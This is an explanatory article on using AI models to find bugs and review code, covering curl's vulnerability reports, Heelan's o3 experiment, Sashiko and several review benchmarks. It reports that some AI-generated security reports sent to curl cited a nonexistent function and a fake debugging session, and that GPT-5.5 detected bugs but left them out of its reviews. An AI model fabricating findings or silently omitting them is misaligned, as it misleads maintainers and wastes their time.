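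Static analysers cost little to run and produce the same results every time. An LWN reader suggested to Diniz that the rules his agents apply could become part of the analyser in GCC, a widely used C compiler, so that nobody would have to pay for a model to apply them. Diniz had doubted this was possible, but after looking into it he said it might become the project's main goal.

### The arithmetic of searching and writing

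Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a certain bug each time it reads the code, and its attempts are independent. The chance that it misses the bug 100 times in a row is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the chance that it finds the bug at least once is 63%. Now suppose that writing a program takes 100 decisions, that the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and that all of them have to be right. The chance of success is again 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A searcher that fails 99 times in 100 is therefore more likely to succeed than a writer that is right 99 times in 100.

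A search needs to succeed only once, but someone has to recognise the success. If the 100 attempts also produce 30 false alarms and nobody can tell them apart from the real bug, the 63% chance of finding it is of little use.

Tests also help models write correct code. If a model gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and tests expose nine out of ten of those errors so that the model can correct them, about 0.1% of decisions remain wrong. Code that depends on 100 independent decisions then has about a 90% chance of being entirely correct (0.999¹⁰⁰). This is probably one reason why the advice to let models check code but not write it has become somewhat less convincing since 2025.

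Real attempts are not independent in the way the first calculation assumes. A given model may never find some bugs, however many attempts it makes. Suppose it has a 2% chance per attempt of finding each of half the bugs and no chance of finding the rest. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts will find only about 43% of the bugs on average, and no number of attempts will find more than half. As the total approaches half, changing the model, prompt or selection of files is more useful than repeating the same attempt.

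Mistakes in writing code also come in groups. A model that misunderstands a company's invoice format may get ten related decisions wrong. At the same overall error rate, grouped mistakes leave more programs with none, so 37% is too pessimistic. Many programs are also useful despite a mistake, as `parse_date` was for years.

### A hundred runs on Linux code

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), Sean Heelan, who searches software for vulnerabilities, measured a success rate of this kind. He had been reading ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and had found a use-after-free bug by hand. The code released its record of a logged-in user while other code could still use that record.

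He tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could find the same bug. He gave it about 3,300 lines of code, which covered one command, the functions it calls up to three calls deep, and the code that receives requests. He explained what ksmbd does, told the model to look for use-after-free bugs, and asked it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The model had no tools and could not run anything. He sent the same request 100 times.

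o3 found the bug in 8 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan also counted 66 runs in which o3 reported no bug and 28 false alarms. These add up to 102, so the figures can't all be exact counts of separate runs. He described o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but with numbers as small as 8 and 3, chance could easily account for the difference.

When Heelan gave o3 the code for all the commands, about 12,000 lines, it found the bug in only 1 of 100 runs. At a success rate of 8% per run, 36 runs give a 95% chance of finding the bug. At 1%, it takes about 300 runs, each almost four times as long, so the search uses roughly 30 times as many tokens. One success in 100 runs gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but the advantage of choosing the right files is clearly large.

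Heelan's repeated runs are close to independent, as the formula requires, because they use the same bug, model and request and differ only in the random sampling of the model's output. The formula is harder to use on a program whose bugs are unknown. Sonnet 3.5, for instance, missed the bug in all 100 runs. This would happen if it could never find the bug, but it would also happen more than a third of the time to a model with a 1% chance of finding it per run.

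In the output from the longer input, Heelan found a bug he hadn't known about. When someone logged off on one connection, the code released the user's record even if a second connection was still using it. He estimated that there was one real report for about every 50 useless ones. If dismissing a report takes ten minutes, finding each real bug takes more than eight hours of work. That is little time for a kernel flaw that can be reached over a network, but a lot for a small memory leak.

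From the report of the new bug, he also learned that his proposed fix for the first one was incomplete. In some of its earlier reports, o3 had avoided his mistake. He admitted that with so many false alarms, he might not have read those reports carefully enough to notice.

A commenter pointed out that the new bug closely resembled the old one. Heelan had also told the model what kind of bug to look for, in code he already knew to be faulty. His experiment is therefore good evidence that a model could find another bug of a specified kind, but weaker evidence that it could do so in an open-ended search. Heelan replied that he recommended thinking of a model as something like a fuzzer, which samples from many possible answers. If there is a way to verify the answers, he wrote, it doesn't matter if 99% of them are nonsense.

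### Five hundred days at curl

In May 2025 curl received a report of a flaw in its code for HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. The report included instructions for reproducing the flaw and the output of a debugging session. Stenberg investigated and found that the function named in the report didn't exist and that the debugging session was fake, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026).

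That month Stenberg wrote, in a message Willison quoted, that curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI help. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) reported that by July about 20% of the year's reports were "AI slop", his name for worthless machine-written text, and only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. He later estimated that the share of valid reports had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

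The curl developers received their first good bug report from an AI tool on 11 August 2025. It came from Big Sleep, a Google project that uses an AI agent to search for vulnerabilities. In September the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent them a list of over 200 suspected faults, mostly found with a tool called ZeroPath, and they merged about 50 fixes from that list. Rogers later sent more lists, as did Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle.

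Most of these bugs were small, such as mixed-up variables, misread return codes and memory leaks in unusual situations. By mid-October the developers had gone through 809 suspected faults and confirmed and fixed about 15%, or roughly 120, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. The other 85% were not all false alarms. In his post on the first lists, he said that few of the reports were completely wrong and that the developers had set many aside as too minor to fix.

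Better models can't fully explain such a quick change, because worthless reports kept coming. In one week of December 2025, curl received six security reports. Two were clearly slop and one was a real problem. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, added that AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. The difference between the good and worthless reports lay largely in how people used the models. Rogers had compared several specialised tools, while others seem to have asked a chatbot for a vulnerability and forwarded whatever it wrote. Stenberg had suspected as early as January 2024 that even a little intelligent human checking would make the results much better.

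According to Stenberg, slop reports had practically disappeared by spring 2026. Reporters now often include a working reproduction of the bug, which they can't produce if the report relies on an invented function. Making one used to be a difficult part of their job, but now takes a prompt or two.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was so good at finding security flaws that only selected organisations would get it at first. Someone with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the report, which listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours, curl's security team confirmed one of them as a vulnerability, with low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and almost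 none were false alarms.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing, though he also wrote that modern AI tools were significantly better at finding flaws than any traditional analyser. curl was an unusually hard test for a new tool, because earlier AI tools had already found the easier bugs and led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. His conclusion about Mythos was also based on only one scan by one person.

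In September, OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding bugs in important open-source programs, found a use-after-free bug in curl that the curl team rated as high severity. It was the first curl vulnerability with that rating since October 2023. A malicious server might have been able to use it to run code on the user's computer, although Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely. The Mythos report in May listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities, so that scan missed this one if it was already in the code.

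### Eleven per cent or ninety-one

On 5 November 2026, OSS Scanner sent curl a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The developers judged 5 to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs and 3 not to be bugs. The remaining claim was completely wrong, since it recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, so it depends on the claim in each report and on what the reader counts as real.

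| | Mythos, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs, or wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Precision if only vulnerabilities count | 20% | 11% |
| Precision if any bug counts | 40% | 91% |

A developer who wants to clean up the code would care more about the 91%, while someone who has to publish a warning for every vulnerability would care more about the 11%. The 11% also reflects a change in the project's standards, since curl had begun to reject unlikely problems that it would once have rated as low-severity vulnerabilities. The Mythos column contains too few claims to compare the two columns fairly.

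Anthropic's own figures for Mythos Preview look much better than curl's. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, assessed 1,752 findings rated high or critical severity in open-source programs. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to deserve such a rating.

One likely reason for the difference is that curl has fewer vulnerabilities left to find. In a program where 50 of 1,000 functions are faulty, a tool that flags 80% of faulty functions and 1% of sound ones would raise 40 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so its precision would be about 80%. Once the developers had fixed all but five of the faulty functions, the same tool would raise 4 true alarms and still about 10 false ones, and its precision would drop to 29%. curl evidently still has plenty of minor bugs, but serious ones have become rare.

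Sorting findings before reporting them can raise precision, but it takes extra work. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft ran MDASH on six open-source projects. MDASH produced thousands of raw findings, which GitHub and Microsoft reduced to 99 checked reports. That is at most about 5% of the raw findings, but it doesn't show how often MDASH was wrong, because merging duplicates would also have reduced the number.

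Microsoft researchers used MDASH to make 59 Linux kernel bug reports, which led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs, or entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). For eight of the flaws, they demonstrated that an ordinary user could take full control of the computer.

The evidence behind "confirmed" bugs can vary. Diniz reproduced only about 140 of his 575 bugs by running Python code, so most of the others depend on someone's reading of the code. He estimated that 10–15% of the findings were still false alarms after review. His tool analyses each extension three times, twice without earlier results and once with them, so that he can see where the first two passes agree. Checking for agreement helps to remove random mistakes, but two passes by the same model can also make the same mistake.

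Diniz's best evidence therefore comes from the extensions' maintainers. The maintainer of Guppy 3, a tool for analysing memory use, fixed 24 of the 30 problems reported to him. When a maintainer identifies a false alarm, Diniz changes the agents' instructions to prevent similar ones.

The security company Trail of Bits keeps a public counter for a similar effort across 70 open-source programs. It has shown 2,036 potential bugs and 466 merged fixes. Projects closed some of these reports without a fix, and others were still pending, so the share of merged fixes doesn't measure precision either.

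### Bugs that have waited for decades

This kind of search can find flaws even in old programs. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a curl release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most the project had ever fixed at once. One had been in the code for 25 years. People found the flaws in a joint effort that followed the Mythos scan, and all 18 were of low or medium severity.

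One of the leaks in the 2025 lists was a simple bug that had been in curl's code for over a decade. A function received a message, checked its length and stopped if the length was wrong. The instruction that released the message's memory came a few lines later, so the function never reached it when the length was wrong. The curl developers test for leaks all the time, but a test exposes a leak only if it runs the exact path that leaks.

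A model can read code without building it, so it can search for bugs in an old program whose compiler no longer runs on any available computer. The program's owners then can't reproduce the reported bugs, though, and have to judge each report by reading the code.

It can also be hard to know what an old program is supposed to do. Three of the five Mythos claims were rejected because curl's documentation described the behaviour in question. A bank's old program may have no such documentation. If a model flags `parse_date` for getting a birthday wrong, there may be nobody still at the bank who knows that a second program corrects it.

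Users report the bugs they run into, so those left in a mature program often appear only with a combination of settings that nobody has tried. Stenberg observed that AI tools tend to find problems no user ever had. He described reports that involved strange sequences of options real applications were unlikely to use, or failures so obvious that any programmer would notice them immediately.

Maurycy Pawłowski-Wieroński, who tried Diniz's tool on Python itself, similarly complained that many of the fixes distracted the maintainers from their own plans, even when the bug was reproducible. Diniz agreed that some findings were not worth fixing and left the choice to the maintainers.

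Vulnerabilities are harder to dismiss on the grounds that no user has encountered them, because an attacker can deliberately create the unlikely conditions that trigger them. For example, no ordinary server would have triggered the high-severity flaw in curl. The argument is much stronger for a memory leak that appears only when a desktop program is about to run out of memory anyway.

### Counting the bugs that nobody found

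Recall is the share of real bugs that a search reports. It is harder to measure than precision because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real program. Testers can plant bugs and count how many a tool finds, or run the tool on old code whose bugs have since been found.

Microsoft tested its MDASH system on both planted bugs and past cases. MDASH found all 21 vulnerabilities planted in a private test program, with no false alarms. It also found 96% of the cases from the previous five years in one part of Windows and 100% in another. However, planted bugs may be easier to find than accidental ones, and past cases include only bugs that somebody has already found, so a tool could find all of them and still miss every bug that remains undiscovered.

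Maintainers have found bugs that the tools missed. Guppy 3's maintainer found further bugs while working through Diniz's report. Eric Soroos, who helps maintain the image library Pillow, called the tool's reports one of the better sets the project had received, but he noticed similar bugs in related functions that the tool had not listed. At curl, the Mythos scan yielded one confirmed vulnerability, and the record release soon afterwards fixed 18. Unless most of the others were very new, the scan had missed them.

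Two searches of the same program can give an estimate of how many bugs remain. Suppose that one search finds 40 bugs, another finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second search found 12 of the 40 bugs on the first list, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the bugs in the program, the total is

30 ÷ 0.3 = 100

Together the searches have found 58 different bugs, so about 42 remain. A larger overlap would mean that fewer were left.

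The estimate assumes that the second search is no more likely to find a bug on the first list than any other bug. Searches with the same model break this assumption, because they tend to find the same bugs and miss the same ones. Torvalds warned people who find a Linux bug with AI that somebody else has probably found it too, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Such duplicates could mean either that few bugs are left or that thousands of people gave similar requests to the same few models.

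curl's experience suggests that different tools do find different bugs. Aisle alone accounts for 35 of its published vulnerabilities, found over about a year in which ZeroPath, OpenAI's Codex Security, Mythos and many independent researchers were searching the same code. Some of the later finds may have been in new code or come from better models, so the sequence doesn't show exactly how much the tools' abilities differ.

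Stenberg proposed another way to tell whether the supply of bugs is running out, by tracking how old vulnerabilities are when they are reported. If tools had already found nearly all the old bugs, they would find only recent ones, and this age would fall towards zero. In curl's records, neither the average nor the median age had begun to fall by mid-2026, and the developers were not fixing fewer bugs either. He concluded that curl was not close to being free of bugs, but noted that one project is weak evidence about software in general.

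His averages cover every vulnerability in curl's history, so they would change slowly. If 200 past vulnerabilities had an average age of seven years and the next 20 were all one year old, the overall average would still be about six and a half years. A better tool may even raise the average at first by finding bugs that have been in the code for decades. Looking at the ages of each year's finds separately would show sooner whether the old bugs are running out.

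## Reviewing proposed changes before they are merged

False alarms do more harm in code review than in bug searches like those at curl, because a code reviewer comments on each proposed change while its author waits to merge it, and most changes contain no serious bug. A bug search produces a list that developers can work through over months.

Reviewers start from a diff, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes. The new version of `parse_date` tries each date month-first and then day-first, so it reads a European customer's "03/04/26" as 4 March instead of 3 April. A reviewer can recognise this error only by knowing that the author wrote the change for European customers. That information may be in the pull request or another file, or it may not be written down anywhere.

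In other ways, a proposed change is easier to judge than an old program. The diff shows which lines are new, and their author is usually still available to explain them.

### From a diff to a comment

OpenCodeReview, a free review system from the Chinese company Alibaba, works much like its competitors but leaves fewer decisions to the model. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps.

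Fixed rules, rather than a model, determine which files are reviewed. They discard binary files, generated code, sample data for tests, and any file whose diff would fill more than 80% of the model's context. They then match each remaining file to a written checklist by type and location, and a project can replace the built-in checklists with its own. The same pull request therefore always gets the same files and checklists, whereas an agent told only to "review this" may look at different files each time. The drawback is that a huge change to a single file gets no machine review.

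The system then starts a separate agent for each file and runs them in parallel. Each agent receives the file's diff, the checklist and the names of the other changed files. It can read up to 500 lines of a file at a time, find files by name, search the project for text and look at the other diffs. It has at most 30 rounds to do this. For `parse_date`, an agent might search for calls to the function, find an import routine for European customers, and post a comment about "03/04/26".

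The comment quotes the code it refers to, because models are unreliable at giving line numbers. Ordinary code searches for the quoted text in the diff and then in the whole file, and calls a model only if both searches fail.

Finally, the same model runs again as a filter. It receives only the diff and the comments, and it removes any comment that the diff contradicts. If an agent had claimed that the new `parse_date` fails on "25/12/26", the filter would delete the comment, because the diff contains the day-first attempt that handles this date. It would keep the comment about the European import, because nothing in the diff contradicts it. For the same reason, it would keep a false claim about another file.

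Other systems divide the work by subject. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of internet traffic, uses up to seven agents to review each change, covering subjects such as security, performance and documentation. Another agent combines their findings into one comment and can block the change.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 10% of changes have a serious bug, and a reviewer catches 60% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound changes. Out of 1,000 changes, it flags 60 of the 100 with a serious bug and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Only 60 of its 150 flags are correct, so its precision is 40%.

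In general, if *b* is the share of changes with a bug, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches and *f* the share of sound changes that it flags,

precision = *bc* ÷ (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

| Changes with a bug | Bugs caught | Sound changes flagged | Real alarms per 1,000 changes | False alarms per 1,000 changes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
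| 10% | 60% | 5% | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| 10% | 60% | 1% | 60 | 9 | 87% |
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 120 | 80 | 60% |

Halving the false alarms improves precision more than raising the catch rate from 60% to 90%. Even a reviewer that caught every bug would reach only 53% precision if it still flagged a tenth of the sound changes, because sound changes outnumber buggy ones nine to one. The same tool is also less precise when it reviews careful programmers' work, because fewer of their changes contain bugs.

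A clean review is weaker evidence than it may seem. In the original example, the reviewer flags nothing in 850 changes, but 40 of them have a serious bug. A clean review therefore lowers the chance of a serious bug from 10% to about 5%.

### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI trained a version of its Codex agent to review code and has it check every pull request in the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explained that they deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because people switch off a noisy reviewer. They wanted it to post only findings with a high value of

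*P*(correct) × saving − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

They gave no values for the time lost. Suppose that catching a real bug in review saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes five more minutes by breaking the developer's concentration. A comment with a 40% chance of being right is worth 24 − 10 − 3 = 11 minutes, and one with a 20% chance is worth 12 − 10 − 4 = −2 minutes. With these figures, the reviewer in the example above is worth having even though most of its alarms are false. A correct comment about a typo in someone's private notes can still have a negative value, because it saves almost no time.

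In OpenAI's tests, a model that could search the whole project and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the diff. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. This rate only approximates precision, because an author may make a harmless change to avoid an argument, or ignore a real bug. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the reviewer. Still, its engineers had good reason to switch off a tool that wasted their time, and a rate above one half suggests that the reviewer was mostly worth using.

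Trębacz and colleagues also found that changes needed fewer repairs after merging, but gave no figures. They called over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### What developers do with the comments

On GitHub, researchers can observe how developers with no stake in a review tool respond to it. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments that three coding agents left in 341 popular Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) and 54.8% for Codex.

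A comment counts as resolved when somebody closes the discussion. People do this after fixing the code, but they can also do it to dismiss a comment they disagree with. Developers also sometimes accept a comment without closing the discussion. The researchers found this in 114 of the 470 still-open discussions they read.

Copilot's lead does not show that it is the better reviewer, because it commented on different things. About 18% of its resolved comments concerned code that did the wrong thing, compared with 88% or more for Cursor and Codex. Many of Copilot's other resolved comments concerned documentation or alternative ways to write the same code, and adding a missing sentence to the documentation is easier than deciding whether a suspected bug is real.

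In 112 of the open discussions, the developers had intentionally done what the agent objected to. For example, one agent complained that an alert disappeared late, and the developer replied that this was the desired behaviour. In another 67, the comment was wrong, though only 4 of these comments relied on something invented. So among the rejected comments, not knowing what the developers wanted was a more common problem than misreading the code. These discussions may not be typical, since more than nine in ten unresolved comments got no reply from developers.

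Cynthia and colleagues also cite Goldman and colleagues, who found that 60–70% of comments from language models stayed unresolved. The tools and projects differ too much between studies for a single figure to be very informative. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 22,000 comments from 16 tools in 178 projects and checked whether the code had changed. How often comments led to changes varied widely between tools. Comments led to changes more often if they were short, if they contained code, or if somebody had asked for the review. Someone who asks for a review presumably wants to act on it, so the last difference may have little to do with the comments.

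In Cynthia and colleagues' data, too, a ready-made code suggestion was the best predictor that developers would resolve a comment. A suggestion that can be applied with one click saves effort when it is right, but it also makes it easier to accept a wrong one without much thought.

Li and colleagues cite a study of 3,109 pull requests in which maintainers merged 45.2% of the changes that only agents had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. They read this as evidence that agent reviews are noisy. But maintainers may also skip reviewing changes that look unpromising, which would leave the worst ones with only an agent review.

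### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

The AI reviews that impressed Torvalds in December 2025 came from early versions of such tools. In March 2026 the Google engineer Roman Gushchin released Sashiko, which reviews every patch sent to the main Linux mailing list. Its prompts are based on ones written by the kernel developer Chris Mason, and Google pays for the computing.

When Linux kernel developers repair a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" line naming the change that introduced it. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, used these lines to collect 1,000 recent bugs. Sashiko found 53% of them, up from just over 30% for an earlier version. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000, and Gushchin doubted that anyone could find some of them by reading the code. The test shows that Sashiko adds a lot to human review, but not whether it could replace human reviewers,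 because the collection leaves out every bug they had caught.

Gushchin found false alarms much harder to measure. From reading the reviews, he thought Sashiko was rarely completely wrong but sometimes flagged too many trivial issues. He asked for a set of changes that experts had certified as perfect, so that he could count how often Sashiko flagged problems in them.

Soon after the release, Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, proposed requiring developers who submit patches to respond to Sashiko's comments. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that other maintainers, particularly Lorenzo Stoakes, objected. Morton put Sashiko's hit rate at about 60%. Stoakes pointed out that this was the share of reviews that found a real bug, and that the share of correct comments was lower. If ten reviews contain three comments each, and six of the reviews each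 have only one correct comment, then 60% of the reviews are useful, but 80% of the comments a developer has to answer are false alarms.

A Microsoft employee who posts as bexelbie looked for other reasons why maintainers might find the tool tiresome. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), he sorted 466 of its findings with a script that searched for telltale phrases. About 72% concerned the patch itself, 12% its effects on existing code, and 9% older bugs that the author of the patch had not introduced. Findings about older bugs were absent from 81% of reviews, but in the rest they took up over a quarter of the text on average. He found almost no repetition between reviews. The script could not check whether any of the findings were correct.

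Kernel developers still disagreed about the review bot Sashiko in May. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, complained that it produced useless noise and objected that it had posted a reviewer's formal statement, which he thought only a human could make. In reply, another developer reported a better experience with ext4, a widely used Linux file system. Its developers had first let Sashiko send reviews only to the maintainer and each patch's author. They found few enough false alarms that they decided to have it post reviews on their public list.

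Both reports may be accurate. Gushchin had written that the model had good instructions for some parts of the kernel but not others, and that even a short list of things to check could reduce false alarms. Torvalds sided with the tool's users. Ferreira (2026), in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*, names Sashiko as the cause of the July dispute in which Torvalds called AI clearly useful. In October, Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported that kernel developers were also using AI from Meta for reviews.

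### What counts as a correct comment

A benchmark for code review needs a list of the comments that a good reviewer would make. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides one for 200 pull requests in ten programming languages. The original human reviews yielded only 391 usable comments, so the researchers had six models write more, and 80 software engineers checked them, with at least two judging each comment. This added 1,114 comments that the human reviewers had not made, though not all of them were necessarily worth making.

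Half of the 1,505 comments on the final list require only the diff. About a third require the whole file, and the rest require other parts of the project.

Another model marks a tool's review by comparing each comment with the list. A comment counts as correct if one on the list raises the same concern about the same place in the code. A useful comment that isn't on the list counts as a false alarm, so the benchmark may understate precision. Li and colleagues ran OpenCodeReview on the benchmark with six models and compared its results with those of the review commands in Claude Code and Codex.

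| Model | OpenCodeReview, precision | OpenCodeReview, recall | Claude Code, precision | Claude Code, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.9% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.8% | 11.7% | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.2% | 18.3% | 8.2% | 23.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.9% | 15.7% | 8.4% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.6% | 12.7% | 8.3% | 16.1% |

With GPT-5.5, OpenCodeReview had a precision of 32.1% and a recall of 15.5%, while Codex had 27.8% and 4.9%.

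Claude Code found more of the listed problems than OpenCodeReview with all five models, but its users would have had to read far more comments to find them. With Opus 4.6, Claude Code posted 5,980 comments, or about 30 per pull request, while OpenCodeReview posted 889. Claude Code also used roughly 15 times as many tokens in that comparison.

Some of the people who built OpenCodeReview also built the benchmark. The models wrote their share of the list inside two systems, Claude Code and an internal review system. If OpenCodeReview grew out of the internal system, the list may contain more of the kind of comment that OpenCodeReview makes. Li and colleagues credit much of OpenCodeReview's precision to the final filter, but they did not test a version without it.

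The same tool can also score very differently in two studies. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code and measured 39.9% precision and 10.1% recall. When they gave it only the diff and the pull request description, precision fell to 8.7% and recall rose to 42.9%. The settings evidently affect how many comments a model makes at least as much as the choice of model does. All these models are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the best current systems may do considerably better.

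The base-rate example points to another limitation of the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues kept only pull requests with more than two comments, at least one of which had led to a change in the code, so the benchmark never tests a tool on a change that needs no comment. Most changes in ordinary use need none, so a tool's precision there could be lower than on the benchmark. Measuring that would require something like the certified perfect changes Gushchin asked for.

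### Models reviewing their own code

A model can find mistakes in code that it wrote itself, partly because checking takes less work than writing. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens it took to write the code. A fresh session also starts without the reasoning that led to the mistake.

If a model always treats "03/04/26" as a date in March when it writes `parse_date`, it will probably do the same when it reviews the function.

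In *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, Caridad (2026) tested whether models find fewer bugs in code from their own product. He did the study for Greptile, a company that sells code review. He collected 500 pull requests by Claude Code and 500 by Codex, with about 1,500 comments that he treated as verified bugs, and had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review all the pull requests three times. Claude Opus 4.7 found 60.0% of the serious bugs in Codex's code and 53.7% of those in Claude Code's, while GPT-5.5 found 62.0% in Claude Code's and 50.5% in Codex's.

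GPT-5.5 did better on Claude's changes and Opus 4.7 did better on those from Codex, so the results can't be explained by one model being the better reviewer overall. Caridad also sorted the bugs into eight types and argued that each model misses the types it tends to introduce. His figures support this for every type except mismatched data formats and broken builds, which are both rare.

Greptile has a commercial interest in the result because it built a feature on it that sends each change to a different company's model. Caridad identified real bugs partly from users' votes and the tone of their replies, which can be misleading. GPT-5.5 also often detected bugs at first but left them out of its reviews, apparently because OpenAI's own instructions told it to avoid noise. This improved after he had to change its instructions to ask for seven to ten comments. The gap of 6 to 12 percentage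 points may therefore depend on how he set up the reviews.

There is less independent evidence. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. Developers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written by Codex and 53% of those on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both. But in a separate test, it found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human code, and its share on Codex's code dropped faster when it was given fewer tokens. The model may miss the same kinds of mistakes when reviewing code as when writing it, but machine-written bugs could also be harder for any reviewer to find. OpenAI did not test another company's model on the same code.

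Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 pull requests in which an AI product had reviewed code written by an AI product, in most cases the same one. Three of the four products that did both jobs left 58–65% more comments on their own code on average, though a small number of very long reviews accounted for most of the difference. The researchers did not check whether the comments were right. The same product may also use different models to write and review code, since Copilot, for instance, can run models from several companies. Their data therefore neither confirm nor contradict Greptile's result.

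In Greptile's data, a model reviewing its own work catches about half of the serious bugs, much better than no review. If the two models missed bugs independently, using both would catch about 81% (1 − 0.48 × 0.39). They surely miss more of the same bugs than that assumes, so the real figure would be lower, but no lower than the 61% that the better reviewer catches alone.

### What review is for

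The Python programmer Glyph objects that people review code mainly to share knowledge and judge its design, and only secondarily to catch bugs. When a colleague reviews the change to `parse_date`, a second person learns that the program handles European dates and where it does so. The colleague might also ask why the function guesses the format at all, when the import routine could pass it the format. Acting on that question would improve the program more than fixing one misread date.

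Even a human reviewer's mistaken comments can spread knowledge. In an April 2026 LWN thread, a kernel developer who liked the review tool Sashiko argued that human reviewers raise false alarms too, but people just call them questions. A commenter, pm215, replied that answering a person's mistaken question passes on knowledge, while nobody learns anything from an answer given to a tool.

One reply to Glyph is that a machine can catch the bugs and leave people to discuss the rest. The same kernel developer used Sashiko this way. It found six things worth changing in a set of his patches, including a few small bugs, and he recommended that developers with complex changes get a second opinion from it before sending them to an overworked maintainer. This division of work also suits the tools' abilities, because many of the comments rejected on GitHub had objected to intentional design decisions.

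Automated review works only if people still read the changes after a machine has checked them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) includes data from 224 organisations with AI projects on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. The number of comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of pull request, which could happen if changes got longer while people wrote as many comments as before.

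*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) suggests weaker human participation. Among the agent-written pull requests that received a review, 58% had comments only from agents and 8% only from people, though some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of those on human work. Such instructions may contain good judgements about design, but colleagues learn from them only if they happen to read them.

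AI-generated code does not seem to save human reviewers effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Some companies would rather remove people from code review. Greptile's *There is an AI Code Review Bubble* predicts that checking code will need "vanishingly little human participation". Greptile's add-on for Claude Code lets a programmer have the agent fix the problems Greptile's reviewer flags, wait for the next review and repeat until no comments remain.

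That loop might well correct the European dates without anyone at the company learning that its customers use two formats. The next programmer to change the import may not need to know, if an agent can find both formats by searching the code. But someone still has to decide whether to ask customers for an unambiguous format such as "2026-04-03", and nobody will consider asking if they don't know about the problem.

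## Security and reliability of the code that models write

Coding agents often write a vulnerability and then recognise it when asked to check the code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. When the result was vulnerable, the researchers asked the agent to review it for bugs, and in 69.9% of cases it identified the flaw it had introduced. The agents reviewed only vulnerable code, so the figure doesn't show how often they would raise false alarms about sound code.

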